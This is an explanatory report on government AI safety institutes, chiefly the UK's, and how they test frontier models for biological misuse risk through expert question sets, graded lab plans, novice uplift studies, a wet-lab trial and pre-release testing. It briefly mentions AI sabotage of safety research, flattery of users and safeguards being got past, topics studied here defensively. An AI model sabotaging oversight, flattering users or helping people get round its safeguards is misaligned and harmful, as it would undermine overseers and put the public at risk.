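# AI safety institutes as centres of expertise, convening and biosecurity risk assessment

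## What AI safety institutes are and what they are meant to do

An AI safety institute is a technical government body that studies and tests advanced AI systems, usually without any power to regulate the companies that build them. Its core staff are researchers and engineers who test new models (a model is the trained program behind a product such as ChatGPT) for dangerous abilities, write guidance for developers and report their findings to ministers. From the start, they have looked for the risk that AI could help people make biological weapons, alongside the risks of cyber-attacks and loss of human control over AI.

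### How the first institutes arose

The UK set up the first AI safety institute. In April 2023 the government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce to pull together its work on the most capable models, and in September it renamed the group the Frontier AI Taskforce. On 26 October Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced an AI Safety Institute. A week later, on the second day of the government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the science secretary, Michelle Donelan, wrote to a House of Lords committee that the taskforce was becoming this more permanent body (*UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, 2023).

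The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gives the institute's mission as to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity from rapid and unexpected advances in AI". Ministers had the problem of ignorance in mind. Oliver Ilott, the institute's director, told a Stanford symposium in 2024 that the "core problem for governments is one of ignorance", according to Digital Watch's *Are AI safety institutes shaping the future of trustworthy AI?*. Read literally, minimising surprise is a modest aim, since a government can see a danger coming and still fail to stop it.

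The United States announced its own institute in November 2023 and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency. Japan followed in February 2024. At a second summit, in Seoul on 21 May 2024, ten countries and the European Union agreed the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (UK government, 2024), in which they praised the new institutes and declared an ambition to build an international network. The network launched that November. The UK institute was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the US institute has been renamed twice.

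### What they have in common

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024), a brief for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes the British, American and Japanese institutes as a "first wave". All three are government bodies with technical experts at their core. They concentrate on the safety of advanced AI and leave the rest of AI policy to other departments. Unlike the EU's AI Office, which has a law to enforce, none of them has regulatory powers.

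Araujo and colleagues think the lack of coercive powers has helped the institutes, because their small staffs avoid the procedures that come with such powers and stay out of some political fights. But they were judging very young organisations. In October 2024 the oldest was less than a year old, and only the British one had published much testing. The UK institute also had far more resources, with around £100 million and dozens of researchers, compared with $10 million and about a dozen staff in the US.

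The same brief divides the work into research, standards and cooperation. All three involve evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do and how it behaves. For biosecurity, it helps to divide the work slightly differently, into four jobs.

Gathering expertise and assessing risk are both part of the research function. An institute first has to hire people who understand the technology as well as the companies do. The US centre recruited Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training models on human feedback, and the UK institute recruited Geoffrey Irving, another well-known safety researcher. These experts then test models and judge how serious the risks are. Guidance is the mildest form of the standards function. It is voluntary advice, such as the US centre's July 2024 draft on managing the misuse of powerful models. Convening is part of the cooperation function and means bringing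 companies, scientists, agencies and governments together to share information or agree on findings, as the UK did at Bletchley when it commissioned an international scientific report on AI risks.

The British institute's work at the start of December 2026 included most of these jobs. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the institute had briefed Prime Minister Andy Burnham on growing risks and would publish details of new international standards before a G20 meeting in Miami, while Burnham was offering its expertise to other countries.

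### The case for a government body, and the case against

AI companies have more money and computers than governments, and they have the models themselves, so it isn't obvious that civil servants should be evaluating them. In 2023, the UK government's first argument for doing so was that only governments can run evaluations that touch on national security, because these require very sensitive knowledge. *AI Safety Institutes* (Variengien and Martinet, 2024), an article for the OECD's AI policy site, makes the same point. A tester has to know the right answer to tell whether a model's answer about a weapon is dangerous or nonsense, and governments classify many of the right answers. The argument is weaker for much of ordinary biology, where the knowledge is in journals and university laboratories and a company can hire the people who have it.

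Governments also created the institutes to make testing more independent. In 2023 most tests of the most advanced models took place inside the companies that had built them, and nobody outside could verify the results. UK ministers promised in *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* to make sure developers were not "marking their own homework".

A government body can also give rival companies a neutral place to share information. Competition law and worries about trade secrets limit what they can tell one another, so a company that discovers a weakness in its own defences may have no good way to warn the others. The UK government proposed that the institute act as a trusted intermediary, taking information from each company and passing on what others need. Araujo and colleagues add that companies are probably more willing to give a government body access to their models than to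 a non-government one, since the state could compel them if they refused.

AI safety institutes face three objections. Access is voluntary, so an institute sees only the models that companies agree to show it. Its guidance may duplicate the work of established standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. Staff who depend on the goodwill of a few companies may judge them too leniently.

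The complaint about access is the best supported. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) cites press reports that in September 2026 the White House asked leading companies to withhold new models from the UK institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. The institute regained access after 17 days and had no legal means of regaining it sooner. British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee called the institute's work invaluable in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), but concluded that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release.

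A House of Commons select committee wants a regulator with its own legal powers, separate from the UK's institute, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. The institute would remain a centre of expertise. Australia's government announced a similar split in November 2026, under which a new regulator would enforce the rules and the country's AI safety institute would supply technical expertise, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026).

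That would also ease the worry about closeness to industry, at least for enforcement. The worry is hard to test because when staff quietly tone down a finding, they leave no public trace. Araujo and colleagues answer the objection about duplication by saying that traditional standards bodies are slow and that institutes can give them drafts and expertise. This seems right as long as the institutes do share their drafts.

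### What the tests measure

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable in existence at the time. Models that were at the frontier in 2023 are no longer there in 2026, so an institute has to repeat its work with each generation of models.

Safeguards are the measures that stop a model from giving harmful help: trained refusals, filters on inputs and outputs, and account monitoring. A tester can examine what a model is able to do with its safeguards off, or how hard it is to get harmful help with them on. The two tests can rank models differently by risk, since a very knowledgeable model with strong safeguards may be less dangerous to the public than a less knowledgeable one with none.

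In pre-release testing, an outside body tests a model before its developer makes it publicly available. Problems are harder to fix after release, and "open-weight" models, which anyone can download and run, may be impossible to recall. The UK institute's first task was to set up such tests. The UK government was cautious about what they could deliver, and said the institute would not designate any system "safe" or be responsible for release decisions.

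Uplift is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with a stated alternative, such as the internet alone. Written out:

uplift = (success rate with the model) − (success rate with the alternative)

Suppose 30 people in 100 complete a task using the internet and 45 in 100 complete it with a model. The uplift is 15 percentage points, and the success rate with the model is one and a half times the rate without it. If the figures were 2 and 3 in 100, the ratio would be the same but the uplift would be only one point. Readers of a headline that gives only the ratio can't tell these cases apart. What the model is compared with matters just as much, because a model that looks impressive compared with no help at all may add little to what people can do with a search engine.

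### The ladder of biological evidence

Evidence about biological risk varies in realism. The least realistic evidence comes from knowledge questions, which the model answers and testers mark against a key. In more realistic studies, people write plans for a biological task, some with a model's help and some without, and experts grade the plans. The most realistic are wet-lab studies, in which people carry out physical laboratory work on a harmless task and researchers compare those who had the model with those who didn't.

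A high score on the questions shows what the model knows, but not how much a person gains from using it, since they might find the same facts with a quick search. Someone planning a project also has to work out which questions to ask, whereas an exam supplies them.

A good plan doesn't show that the work would succeed in the laboratory either, because a grader can judge only what is written. Laboratory work depends heavily on hands-on skill, and on noticing that a step has gone wrong and working out why. Much of this knowledge is never written down.

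Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose a novice's project succeeds only if the information, the plan and the bench work are all right, with chances of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.05, each assuming the earlier parts went well. The overall chance of success is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.05, or 1 in 100. A model that made the information and the plan perfect but didn't help with the bench work would raise that chance to 1 in 20. Governments should take that fivefold increase seriously, but the project would still very probably fail. If the model could also coach the novice at the bench and raise the last figure to 0.5, the chance would be 1 in 2. The two models would get the same scores on questions and plans, so only a wet-lab study could distinguish them.

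Even the highest level of testing does not fully reproduce a real attack. The task is a harmless substitute, and the organisers provide the laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain without attracting attention.

A low score on a question set is more informative than a high one. A model that fails basic questions is unlikely to give much useful guidance in the laboratory, so question sets make a quick first screen. However, testers may fail to draw out what a model can do. The UK government called this problem the "evaluation-capability gap" in 2023 and set the institute to work on it. Wet-lab studies are more realistic, but they can take months, compared with hours or days for a question set, and developers may have released a newer model by then.

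### Four steps of evidence

Showing that an institute is worth having requires evidence that it was active, that it produced a sound output, that this output changed a decision, and that the change lowered risk.

An imaginary institute receives a new model three weeks before release. Twenty of its staff test the model, so the institute is active. They find that a filter lets through 30 of 200 harmful requests it should block, and a separate team gets the same result, so the finding is sound. The developer postpones the release, repairs the filter and passes a repeat test. If the developer wasn't going to make the repair anyway, the institute's work has changed a decision. It may also have reduced risk by preventing someone from getting dangerous help, but nobody has observed this.

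Evidence for an early step is easily mistaken for evidence for a later one. Cavanaugh and Camilleri call the UK institute "highly effective" and point first to the dozens of vulnerabilities it has found in models before release, citing the annual report of its parent department. Showing that developers fixed those vulnerabilities, and would otherwise have missed them, requires separate evidence, ideally dated changes to a product or a release plan. A developer's thanks are some evidence, but companies have their own reasons to be polite to a government tester.

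Lower risk is the hardest step to demonstrate because catastrophic biological attacks are so rare. Suppose the yearly chance of one is 1% and an institute's work halves it. The chance of ten years without an attack is then about 95%, compared with 90% without the institute, so ten such years would be almost no evidence that the institute worked. An attack-free record would have to last about 600 years to be twenty times as likely with the institute as without it. It is also impossible to observe what would have happened without the institute, and people who give up on an attack seldom announce it.

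People close to the institutes have acknowledged that success is hard to measure. Centre for Future Generations' *The global AI safety institute network, explained* warned in 2024 that outcomes were hard to assess because the network was so young. Akiko Murakami, the head of Japan's institute, blamed the pace of AI development and called for "alternative metrics", Digital Watch reports. For rare catastrophes, the problem will remain even as the network matures. Researchers can still measure things that plausibly affect the risk of a disaster, such as how much a model helps a novice carry out an attack or how many hours an expert needs to break through its safeguards. A fall in the first or a rise in the second is decent evidence that risk has gone down, if the account of how an attack would happen is right.

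## How the UK institute measures biological risk

The UK institute measures how far AI could help someone misuse biology in five ways. Its staff ask a model questions, grade the laboratory plans it writes, test its advice on failed experiments, give it computer tasks to complete on its own, and compare people who have a model with people who have only the internet. Only the last method measures uplift directly, because the other four, though cheaper, test the model alone.

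### The team and what it keeps secret

The institute, often called AISI, classes this work as "dual-use science", meaning research that people can use for good or harm. According to AISI's *Our Research Agenda*, it hires from leading companies and universities, and it wants both machine-learning engineers and specialists in biology and other fields of risk. The specialists decide what a correct answer must contain and check the marking. Most of those who check it have a PhD in the relevant discipline.

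Published figures on the institute's size differ because they count different things, and none gives a separate figure for biology. The £100 million that Araujo and colleagues cited in 2024 was the government's initial commitment to the whole institute, not an annual budget. Araujo and colleagues also counted dozens of researchers in late 2024. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (D'Cruz, Pearson and colleagues, 2025), the institute's first public review of its test results, was published in December 2025 and lists at least 40 authors, but they work on everything from hacking to emotional dependence on chatbots.

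The institute's partners include the National Cyber Security Centre, the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (the Ministry of Defence's research arm) and what it calls the national security community. Government experts help it decide which attackers and scenarios to worry about, and therefore which questions to ask, and it shares its results with them. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) adds that the findings reach AI companies and help them make "risk-aware deployment decisions", but gives no example of such a decision on biology. So far, this is evidence that the institute's findings are being shared, but not that they have changed anyone's decisions.

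Outsiders see only part of this work. The research agenda lists dual-use science among its areas of risk but gives no details, and in the Trends Report the institute withholds the details of its high-risk tasks and doesn't say which company's model produced which result. According to AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute shared its results mostly with government and the companies for its first two years. It has good reason to keep the tasks secret, because a list of questions that separate dangerous knowledge from harmless knowledge would be useful to an attacker, and a model trained on the questions could pass the test from memory. But outsiders can't rerun the tests, so readers have to take much of the work on trust.

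### Questions written by experts

The institute published its first results in May 2024, after testing five models that it identified only by the names of colours. It reported that several of them answered more than 600 private questions on biology and chemistry about as well as people with PhD-level training. The models were much worse at working alone. Only two could finish short tasks as agents (models that use software tools to do a job in several steps), and none managed complex planning, according to a summary by Longterm Wiki, an online reference site. Those models are long out of date, but the results are still a useful starting point because they show when a lack of book knowledge stopped being the models' obvious weakness.

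AISI's *Early insights from developing question answer evaluations for frontier AI* describes how the institute writes its questions. They are open-ended, and answers usually run to between 100 and 400 words. Multiple-choice questions would be easier to mark, but a model can get those right by ruling out the wrong options, and real users don't supply options. Writers try to phrase a question as the person they are worried about would, which may mean including a layperson's misconception. They also try to avoid questions that a quick internet search would answer. People or models then attempt the questions, and the writers revise them, usually two or three times.

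A second AI model does most of the marking, comparing each answer with guidance written by experts and grading it correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. A model's answers vary between attempts, so the institute typically collects five answers to each question and averages the grades. When a model is much more capable than earlier ones, or comes from an unfamiliar family, human experts grade 50 of its answers for each question set and the institute compares their grades with the automatic ones. It measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, and reports scores of 0.75 to 0.90, which are respectable for essay-style answers.

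By the time of the Trends Report, the institute had two private question sets, one for biology and one for chemistry, each with more than 280 questions. The human baseline came from people with PhDs or equivalent professional experience, and some qualified through four or more years in biosecurity policy. They scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. The institute's chart shows the 38% figure, but the institute also gives an inconsistent range of 40–50% for biology PhD holders. Models first beat the biology experts in early 2024, and the best now exceed them by up to 60%.

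That 60% is a ratio. It can't mean 60 percentage points, because the same chart places the models of 2022 at 0.4 below the experts, and nobody can score 40 points less than 38%. So the best model's score was about:

38% × 1.6 = 61%

A model with 61% on a hard exam that specialists fail is impressive, though it still drops almost two marks in every five.

The comparison depends on the quality of the expert baseline, but the institute doesn't say how many experts sat the test, how long they had or whether they could search the web. In its own account of the method, it stresses that these choices matter, since experts with plenty of time and web access come close to the best that humans can do, while people in a hurry don't. It also admits to a problem with motivation. When it paid people per answer, with a bonus for correct ones, some gave short, wrong answers to hard questions and moved on.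 If the experts in the biology baseline were rushed, poorly motivated or unable to search the web, the models would look better than they are. Correcting for this probably wouldn't erase the 23-point gap, but it could shrink it.

### Written plans

The institute also asks models for complete laboratory plans. *Long-Form Tasks* (Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink, December 2024) sets out the method. A tester gives the model a general goal and asks for step-by-step instructions that a human expert would need several hours to write perfectly. Another model then marks the plan from 0 to 10 against a list of requirements drawn up by specialists. It starts at the lowest mark and works up until it reaches a requirement that the plan fails. A plan counts as "feasible" if it scores 5 or more, since a plan with a lower score is missing something essential and wouldn't work. The marker grades every plan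 ten times, and the institute takes the median.

The public example was a harmless task, planning how to make petunias resistant to a pesticide without the modification spreading to other plants. The automatic marker rated 86% of the plans from OpenAI's o1-preview as feasible, and 61% of those from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Human experts then reviewed a small sample of the plans that the marker had passed and lowered the marks of more than 70% of that sample. The main disagreement was over a particular component that the marking scheme required plans to name. The experts enforced this requirement, but the marker tended not to.

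If every one of those downgrades took a plan below the line, and the same share applied to o1-preview, its 86% would fall to about 26%. Neither assumption is certain, and Pencharz and colleagues note that the missing detail may not have mattered much to whether the plan would work. They also report that automatic and human marks correlated strongly after several rounds of revision. But the revisions for one task don't carry over to the next, so every new task needs its own human check.

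By December 2025 the institute was reporting that models had first produced feasible plans for its dual-use tasks in late 2024, and that they now outperformed PhD-level experts at writing such plans, taking seconds rather than hours. It also had some of the plans tested in a real laboratory to check whether their scores were meaningful. This is the right check, but it would be much more persuasive if the institute had said how many plans it tested and how many worked. Even then, a novice may be unable to carry out a plan that works for a trained scientist.

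### Troubleshooting and agent tasks

Most experiments go wrong at some point, and a novice who can't work out why is stuck. The institute therefore tests AI models on a set of questions about common laboratory failures. AI models mark the answers, which the institute compares with those of human experts. The experts scored 44% on the biology questions and 38% on the chemistry ones. A model first beat them in mid-2024. The institute says that every frontier model it tests can now beat them, and that the best score almost 90% higher, which would mean roughly 83% on the biology questions.

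A harder version uses photographs, since a confused beginner is more likely to send a picture than a technical description. The experts scored 42%, 48% and 64% on three such tasks, which the institute doesn't identify. Models were far worse than a PhD student at reading these pictures until mid-2025, when some outperformed the experts for the first time. This may matter more to a novice than any gain on the written questions, because much of a supervisor's job is noticing what has gone wrong.

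Researchers outside government have built a similar test, the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical problems in virus research. Test-takers, human or AI, must pick out every true statement from a list. Experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use anything except AI models and their colleagues. The best model outperformed 94% of expert virologists, even on questions within their own specialities (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*). Two independent teams, using different questions and different marking, have therefore both found models ahead of specialists, so a quirk of the institute's private test is unlikely to explain the result.

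In agent tasks, the model does the work itself, using web search and specialist software to design DNA on a computer. In the easy version, the testers tell the model which database entries to fetch, while in the hard version it has to work that out from a general description. Models can now find the right material in the hard version too, but they still struggle to produce a complete design, for instance because they put the parts in the wrong order. The institute thinks AI help might cut this kind of work from weeks to days. It reports no human score for comparison, so the results are hard to interpret.

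SecureBio, a biosecurity research group, compared frontier models with human experts on related tasks in *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks*. The experts were PhD biologists with at least a year of molecular biology experience and two years of coding experience. SecureBio reports that the models consistently matched or beat them where the technical procedure was well documented, but that results were more mixed where the task called for biological creativity. This roughly fits the institute's finding that models are good at looking things up and worse at putting everything together.

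### Studies with novices

Pencharz and colleagues call the human uplift study the "gold standard". The institute has run several, but they are expensive and can take weeks, so it developed the other tests.

Its best-known biology result comes from one of these studies, in which non-experts wrote plans for "viral recovery", meaning the recreation of a virus. Participants with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan compared with those who had only the internet. The confidence interval, which is the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 2.8 to 7.9, and even the low end is a large effect.

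The institute doesn't say how many people took part, how often either group succeeded, or which model they used. The width of the interval gives a rough idea of the study's size. In a simple comparison of two groups, an interval that narrow would require at least about 130 plans per group, though there could have been far fewer participants if each wrote several plans. This looks like a real study of decent size, but the missing success rates matter more than the missing headcount, because without them nobody can convert the 4.7 figure into a change in anyone's chance of success.

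The institute also reports that in its internal studies novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with a model's help, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. It gives no numbers and mentions no control group. Some novices might have succeeded without the model, so the results reported so far are little evidence of uplift. Heavier users may also have succeeded more often because the keenest participants probably asked the most questions and worked the hardest. The institute says it hopes to publish more of these results.

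### What "five times" means

The 4.7 is a ratio of odds, and people often mistake it for a ratio of probabilities. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reported that models make it "almost five times more likely" that a non-expert can write a feasible plan. Most readers would take this to mean five times the probability. The odds of success are the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing:

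odds = p ÷ (1 − p)

Suppose that 10% of people succeed using the internet alone. Their odds are 0.10 ÷ 0.90, or 0.111. Five times that is 0.556. To turn the odds back into a probability, divide them by one plus themselves:

0.556 ÷ 1.556 = 0.357, or about 36%

Five times the probability would have been 50%. Both would be alarming, but they differ by 14 people in every hundred. The gap between the two readings also depends on the starting point. With the institute's exact figure of 4.7:

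| Success with the internet alone | Success at 4.7 times the odds | Ratio of probabilities | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9% | 4.4 | 7 |
| 10% | 34% | 3.4 | 24 |
| 40% | 76% | 1.9 | 36 |

When success is rare, the odds ratio and the ratio of probabilities are nearly equal. When success is common, they differ widely, and if the starting rate is 40%, a fivefold increase in probability is impossible because it would give 200%. The institute's result would fit any row of this table. A policymaker would want to know which row applies, because a rise from 2% to 9% leaves nearly all novices unable to write a workable plan, while after a rise from 40% to 76% most can.

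### A trial in a real laboratory

The strongest public evidence on hands-on work comes from outside the institute. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Seventy-seven were randomly assigned to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. They came to a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The organisers gave them goals and safety training but no instructions, and they had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

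The study had five tasks. The three core tasks represented the main stages of producing a virus from its genetic sequence, but they used harmless materials and were kept separate so that nobody was building anything dangerous. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without the filters that normally screen for dangerous requests. The team registered its main outcome in advance, and the people who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them. The study was not wholly independent of the field it examined. Two of its funders, including the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had representatives on the advisory board. Alex Anwyl-Irvine, who worked on the Trends Report with D'Cruz, also sat on the board. The funders had no authority over the design.

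In the AI group, 5.2% of participants completed all three core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet group. A panel of experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 27% for the AI group and 12% for the internet group.

Those percentages stand for very few people:

AI group: 4 ÷ 77 = 5.2%

Internet group: 5 ÷ 76 = 6.6%

One more success in the AI group would have made the two rates practically equal, and two more would have put the AI group ahead. The organisers had planned the trial assuming that 18.8% would succeed with the internet and 40.4% with AI, or about 14 and 31 completions, but there were only nine completions in total.

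With so few completions, the trial could easily have missed a sizeable effect. From a base of 6.6%, doubling the odds of success would give the AI group a success rate of about 12%, or nine or ten completions instead of five. Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect of that size. If AI tripled the odds, the AI group would have about 13 completions on average, and the trial would still miss the effect about one time in four. The finding of no significant difference therefore doesn't show that AI makes no difference.

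The trial does provide evidence against a very large effect. The ratio of the two groups' success rates was 0.79, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Multiplying the odds of success by 4.7, the institute's figure, would raise a base rate of 6.6% to about 25%, a ratio of 3.8, which is well outside the interval. Mid-2025 models therefore probably didn't help people complete this work at the bench as much as they helped people write plans.

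More people succeeded at single tasks, and the AI group did better on four of the five. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 53 of 77 people succeeded with AI and 42 of 76 without. If the models made no difference, a gap at least that large in their favour would occur by chance about 6% of the time. The AI group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner. The researchers divided some tasks into smaller stages, and for 21 of the 22 stages, more people reached the stage in the AI group than in the other group. These results suggest that the models helped people get started and get further, although hardly anyone in either group reached the end.

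Hong and colleagues fitted a single statistical model to the results of all five tasks. They estimate that AI multiplies a novice's chance of succeeding at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Under their model, the probability that AI helps at all is about 86%. The best guess is a modest benefit, but this is uncertain because the interval includes 1, which would mean no effect, and because they chose this analysis only after seeing how few people had finished.

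The chat records help explain why the benefit was modest. Models often gave wrong answers on a task that required exact genetic sequences and materials. People with AI placed their first orders for materials sooner, but they were no quicker to order the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, which makes sense for skills that are easier to learn by copying than by reading. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded a picture, though models can interpret pictures of experiments. People who used the models more were not clearly more successful at growing cells, which weakens the institute's suggestion that heavier use leads to success.

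Better-trained users might have got more out of the same models. Everyone in the trial had four hours of training in using AI, while a determined attacker might practise for months. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. But the trial was easier than a real attack in that nobody had to combine the tasks into one project.

### A larger gain on the computer

In the same month Zhang and colleagues, most of whom worked at the AI company Scale AI or at SecureBio, published results that seem to point the other way. They gave novices eight sets of biology problems to solve on a computer, some of which took up to 13 hours. Participants with AI models were 4.16 times more accurate than those without (interval 2.63 to 6.87). Four of the sets also had scores from experts who had used the internet, and novices with AI beat the experts on three of them.

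Fifty-seven people took part. Ten people without a scientific background did the written and multiple-choice problems over two months, alternating between working with and without AI so that each served as their own comparison. The other 47, who had scientific or technical training and could program, did the longer coding problems. Each usually did one task, either with AI or without. Most of the problem sets therefore used only ten people, which is a small sample however many questions they answered. A few participants also found some of the public questions and their answers online, so the researchers stopped collecting data on one set early.

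The 4.16 may well be another odds ratio. Zhang and colleagues describe a roughly fourfold improvement on one test as the most extreme case. An average can't exceed the largest number in it, so if 4.16 were a plain ratio of accuracy, every set of problems would have had to show about the same gain as the most extreme one. An odds ratio would resolve this, but it would also mean that accuracy improved by less than the headline figure suggests.

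They found that the models often did better alone than novices did with a model's help. The novices ignored good answers or didn't ask questions in a way that produced them. Hong and colleagues point out that specialists write the questions in exams such as the Virology Capabilities Test, using the right technical terms, while a beginner may not know the terms or recognise a bad answer. The institute's tests of models alone therefore don't show how well a novice would do with a model's help. When a model outscores PhD-level experts, a novice using it may not perform at PhD level and is likely to do worse than the model, at least for now.

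### How all the results can be true

The studies asked people to do different things:

| Study | People | Compared with | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, written plans | Non-experts, number not given | Internet alone | A plan marked feasible | 4.7 times the odds (2.8 to 7.9) |
| AISI, laboratory work | Novices, number not given | No group reported | Completing hard laboratory tasks | Some succeeded, no figures |
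| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Internet alone | Completing three core laboratory tasks | 5.2% with AI, 6.6% without |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Internet without AI | Correct answers on computer-based problems | 4.16 times more accurate (2.63 to 6.87) |

The two large gains were both in computer-based work, while the small or missing gain was in laboratory work. The most likely reason for the difference is what participants had to produce. The choice of model doesn't explain the difference well, because Zhang's and Hong's participants used largely the same generation of models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The institute doesn't name its model, so readers can't check this for its study. The participants also differed somewhat between the studies, but all of them were beginners in biology.

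Some invented numbers show how a big gain in planning can nearly vanish at the bench. Suppose that 33% of novices can write a workable plan using the internet, and that one in five of those goes on to succeed in the laboratory. Then 6.6% succeed overall, which is the internet group's rate in the trial. Now give them a model that multiplies the odds of a workable plan by 4.7 and does nothing for their hands:

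| | Internet alone | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Workable plan | 33% | 70% |
| Success in the laboratory, given a plan | 20% | 20% |
| Overall success | 6.6% | 14% |
| Expected completions among 77 people | 5 | 11 |

In this example, the institute's result is exactly right and the model doubles the number of people who succeed, but a trial the size of Hong's would have roughly an even chance of failing to detect the increase. If the model also gave bad advice during the lab work, as the models in the trial sometimes did, the increase would be smaller and harder to detect.

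The institute's result still matters, because a person who can't write a plan can't begin. If more people can plan, more will reach the laboratory, and some of them will already have the skills or be able to hire people who do. But the result supports only the claim that AI makes planning easier for novices, not the stronger claim that novices with AI are five times as likely to make a virus. The only large trial of laboratory work suggests that they weren't in mid-2025.

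All of these measurements are getting old. The Trends Report covers models released up to October 2025, and it may underestimate their abilities, because the institute often can't retrain a model to bring those out and doesn't always build special software around it. Hong's and Zhang's participants used models from the first eight months of 2025. The posts that AISI published in late April and early May 2026 covered topics such as hacking, flattery and sabotage of safety research, and included no new laboratory figures to compare with the trial's. Repeating the trial with current models, enough participants to detect a doubling, and published success rates for both groups would be more useful than another exam on which models outscore PhDs.

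## Testing models and their safeguards before release

In a pre-release test, an institute has days or weeks to apply these methods to a model. The developer gets the results before deciding whether to release it. Biology is usually one of several subjects tested, along with hacking and the model's ability to work unsupervised.

### How a test runs

Testing starts with a voluntary agreement. According to AISI, leading companies including Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed at Bletchley in 2023 to collaborate on safety evaluations. In August 2024, the US centre signed memorandums with Anthropic and OpenAI that covered access to models before and after release. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes them as the first of their kind between the US government and industry. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*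 (Jackson, 2024) notes that they were not legally binding.

According to UK AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024), the institute couldn't test every new model, so it picked those it thought most likely to have harmful abilities. It judged this partly by the computing power used in training, and also considered how accessible the model would be.

The kind of access testers have to a model matters as much as having access at all. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published in October 2024, lists what a good test needs. Testers want the version the public will get and a "helpful only" version, which the developer hasn't trained to refuse requests. They want to switch the other safeguards on and off, and to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own examples. They also want to talk to the engineers who know the model best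 and see the company's own test results.

All this is necessary because a model that knows the answer to a dangerous question but refuses to give it scores zero on a question set, just like a model that doesn't know the answer. The difference becomes very important if somebody later gets past the safeguards, because the first model could then give the answer.

Developers may not have given this much access at first. When Anthropic released the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, it announced that the UK institute had tested a near-final version. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that the institute had probably received only the shallowest access, since Anthropic would have mentioned deeper access. This is a reasonable suspicion, but it rests on what Anthropic left out of its announcement. Google DeepMind, by contrast, had let outside testers turn safety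 protections down or off. By May 2026, developers were "frequently" giving the US centre models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

The UK institute does as much work as it can before it gets access to a model. Staff write the tests, have them reviewed and draft the report, including the form its main claims will take. This saves time and makes it harder to look for an exciting result afterwards. Once they have access, they practise on a separate set of tasks, fix any faults in their software, and then run the real tests.

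In 2024 the institute was trying out three levels of testing, which it described as an ideal it was still working towards:

| Level | What it involves | When the institute uses it | Time for the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Automated tests | To look quickly for possible problems | A few days |
| Standard | Manual work to draw out abilities, new attacks on safeguards, some expert probing | When a light test suggests a relevant jump in ability | One to two weeks |
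| Elevated | Full expert probing, sometimes studies with human participants | After a large jump or a worrying standard test | Several weeks |

Even a light test takes one to two weeks, including the time to check and write up the results. An eight-week laboratory trial like the one Hong and colleagues ran would be difficult to fit in before a release. Pre-release assessments of a model's biological risks will therefore rest mostly on question sets, written plans and computer tasks. If a light test wrongly finds no cause for concern, nobody runs the more intensive one. The institute says it doesn't yet know how often this happens.

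Finally, the institute reports its findings to the developer, ideally in time for the developer to act on them. Some of the results may become public later. The UK institute's policy is to publish a selection and withhold anything commercially sensitive or related to national security.

### The first joint tests

The UK institute had begun pre-release testing by early 2024, and that April it agreed with its American counterpart to test models jointly and share access to them, according to UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work*. Their first published joint test was of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October 2024, and their second was of OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December. In each case, the two institutes ran separate tests and helped each other interpret the results.

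The testers compared the upgraded Sonnet with its predecessor and with two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-preview. They later compared o1 with all four of these models. Such comparisons help show how much a release would change. A new model that is far ahead of others in biology adds more risk than one that only matches what anyone can already use. But the testers warned that small differences between models in the first test might reflect their software, which they had designed mainly around the Sonnet models.

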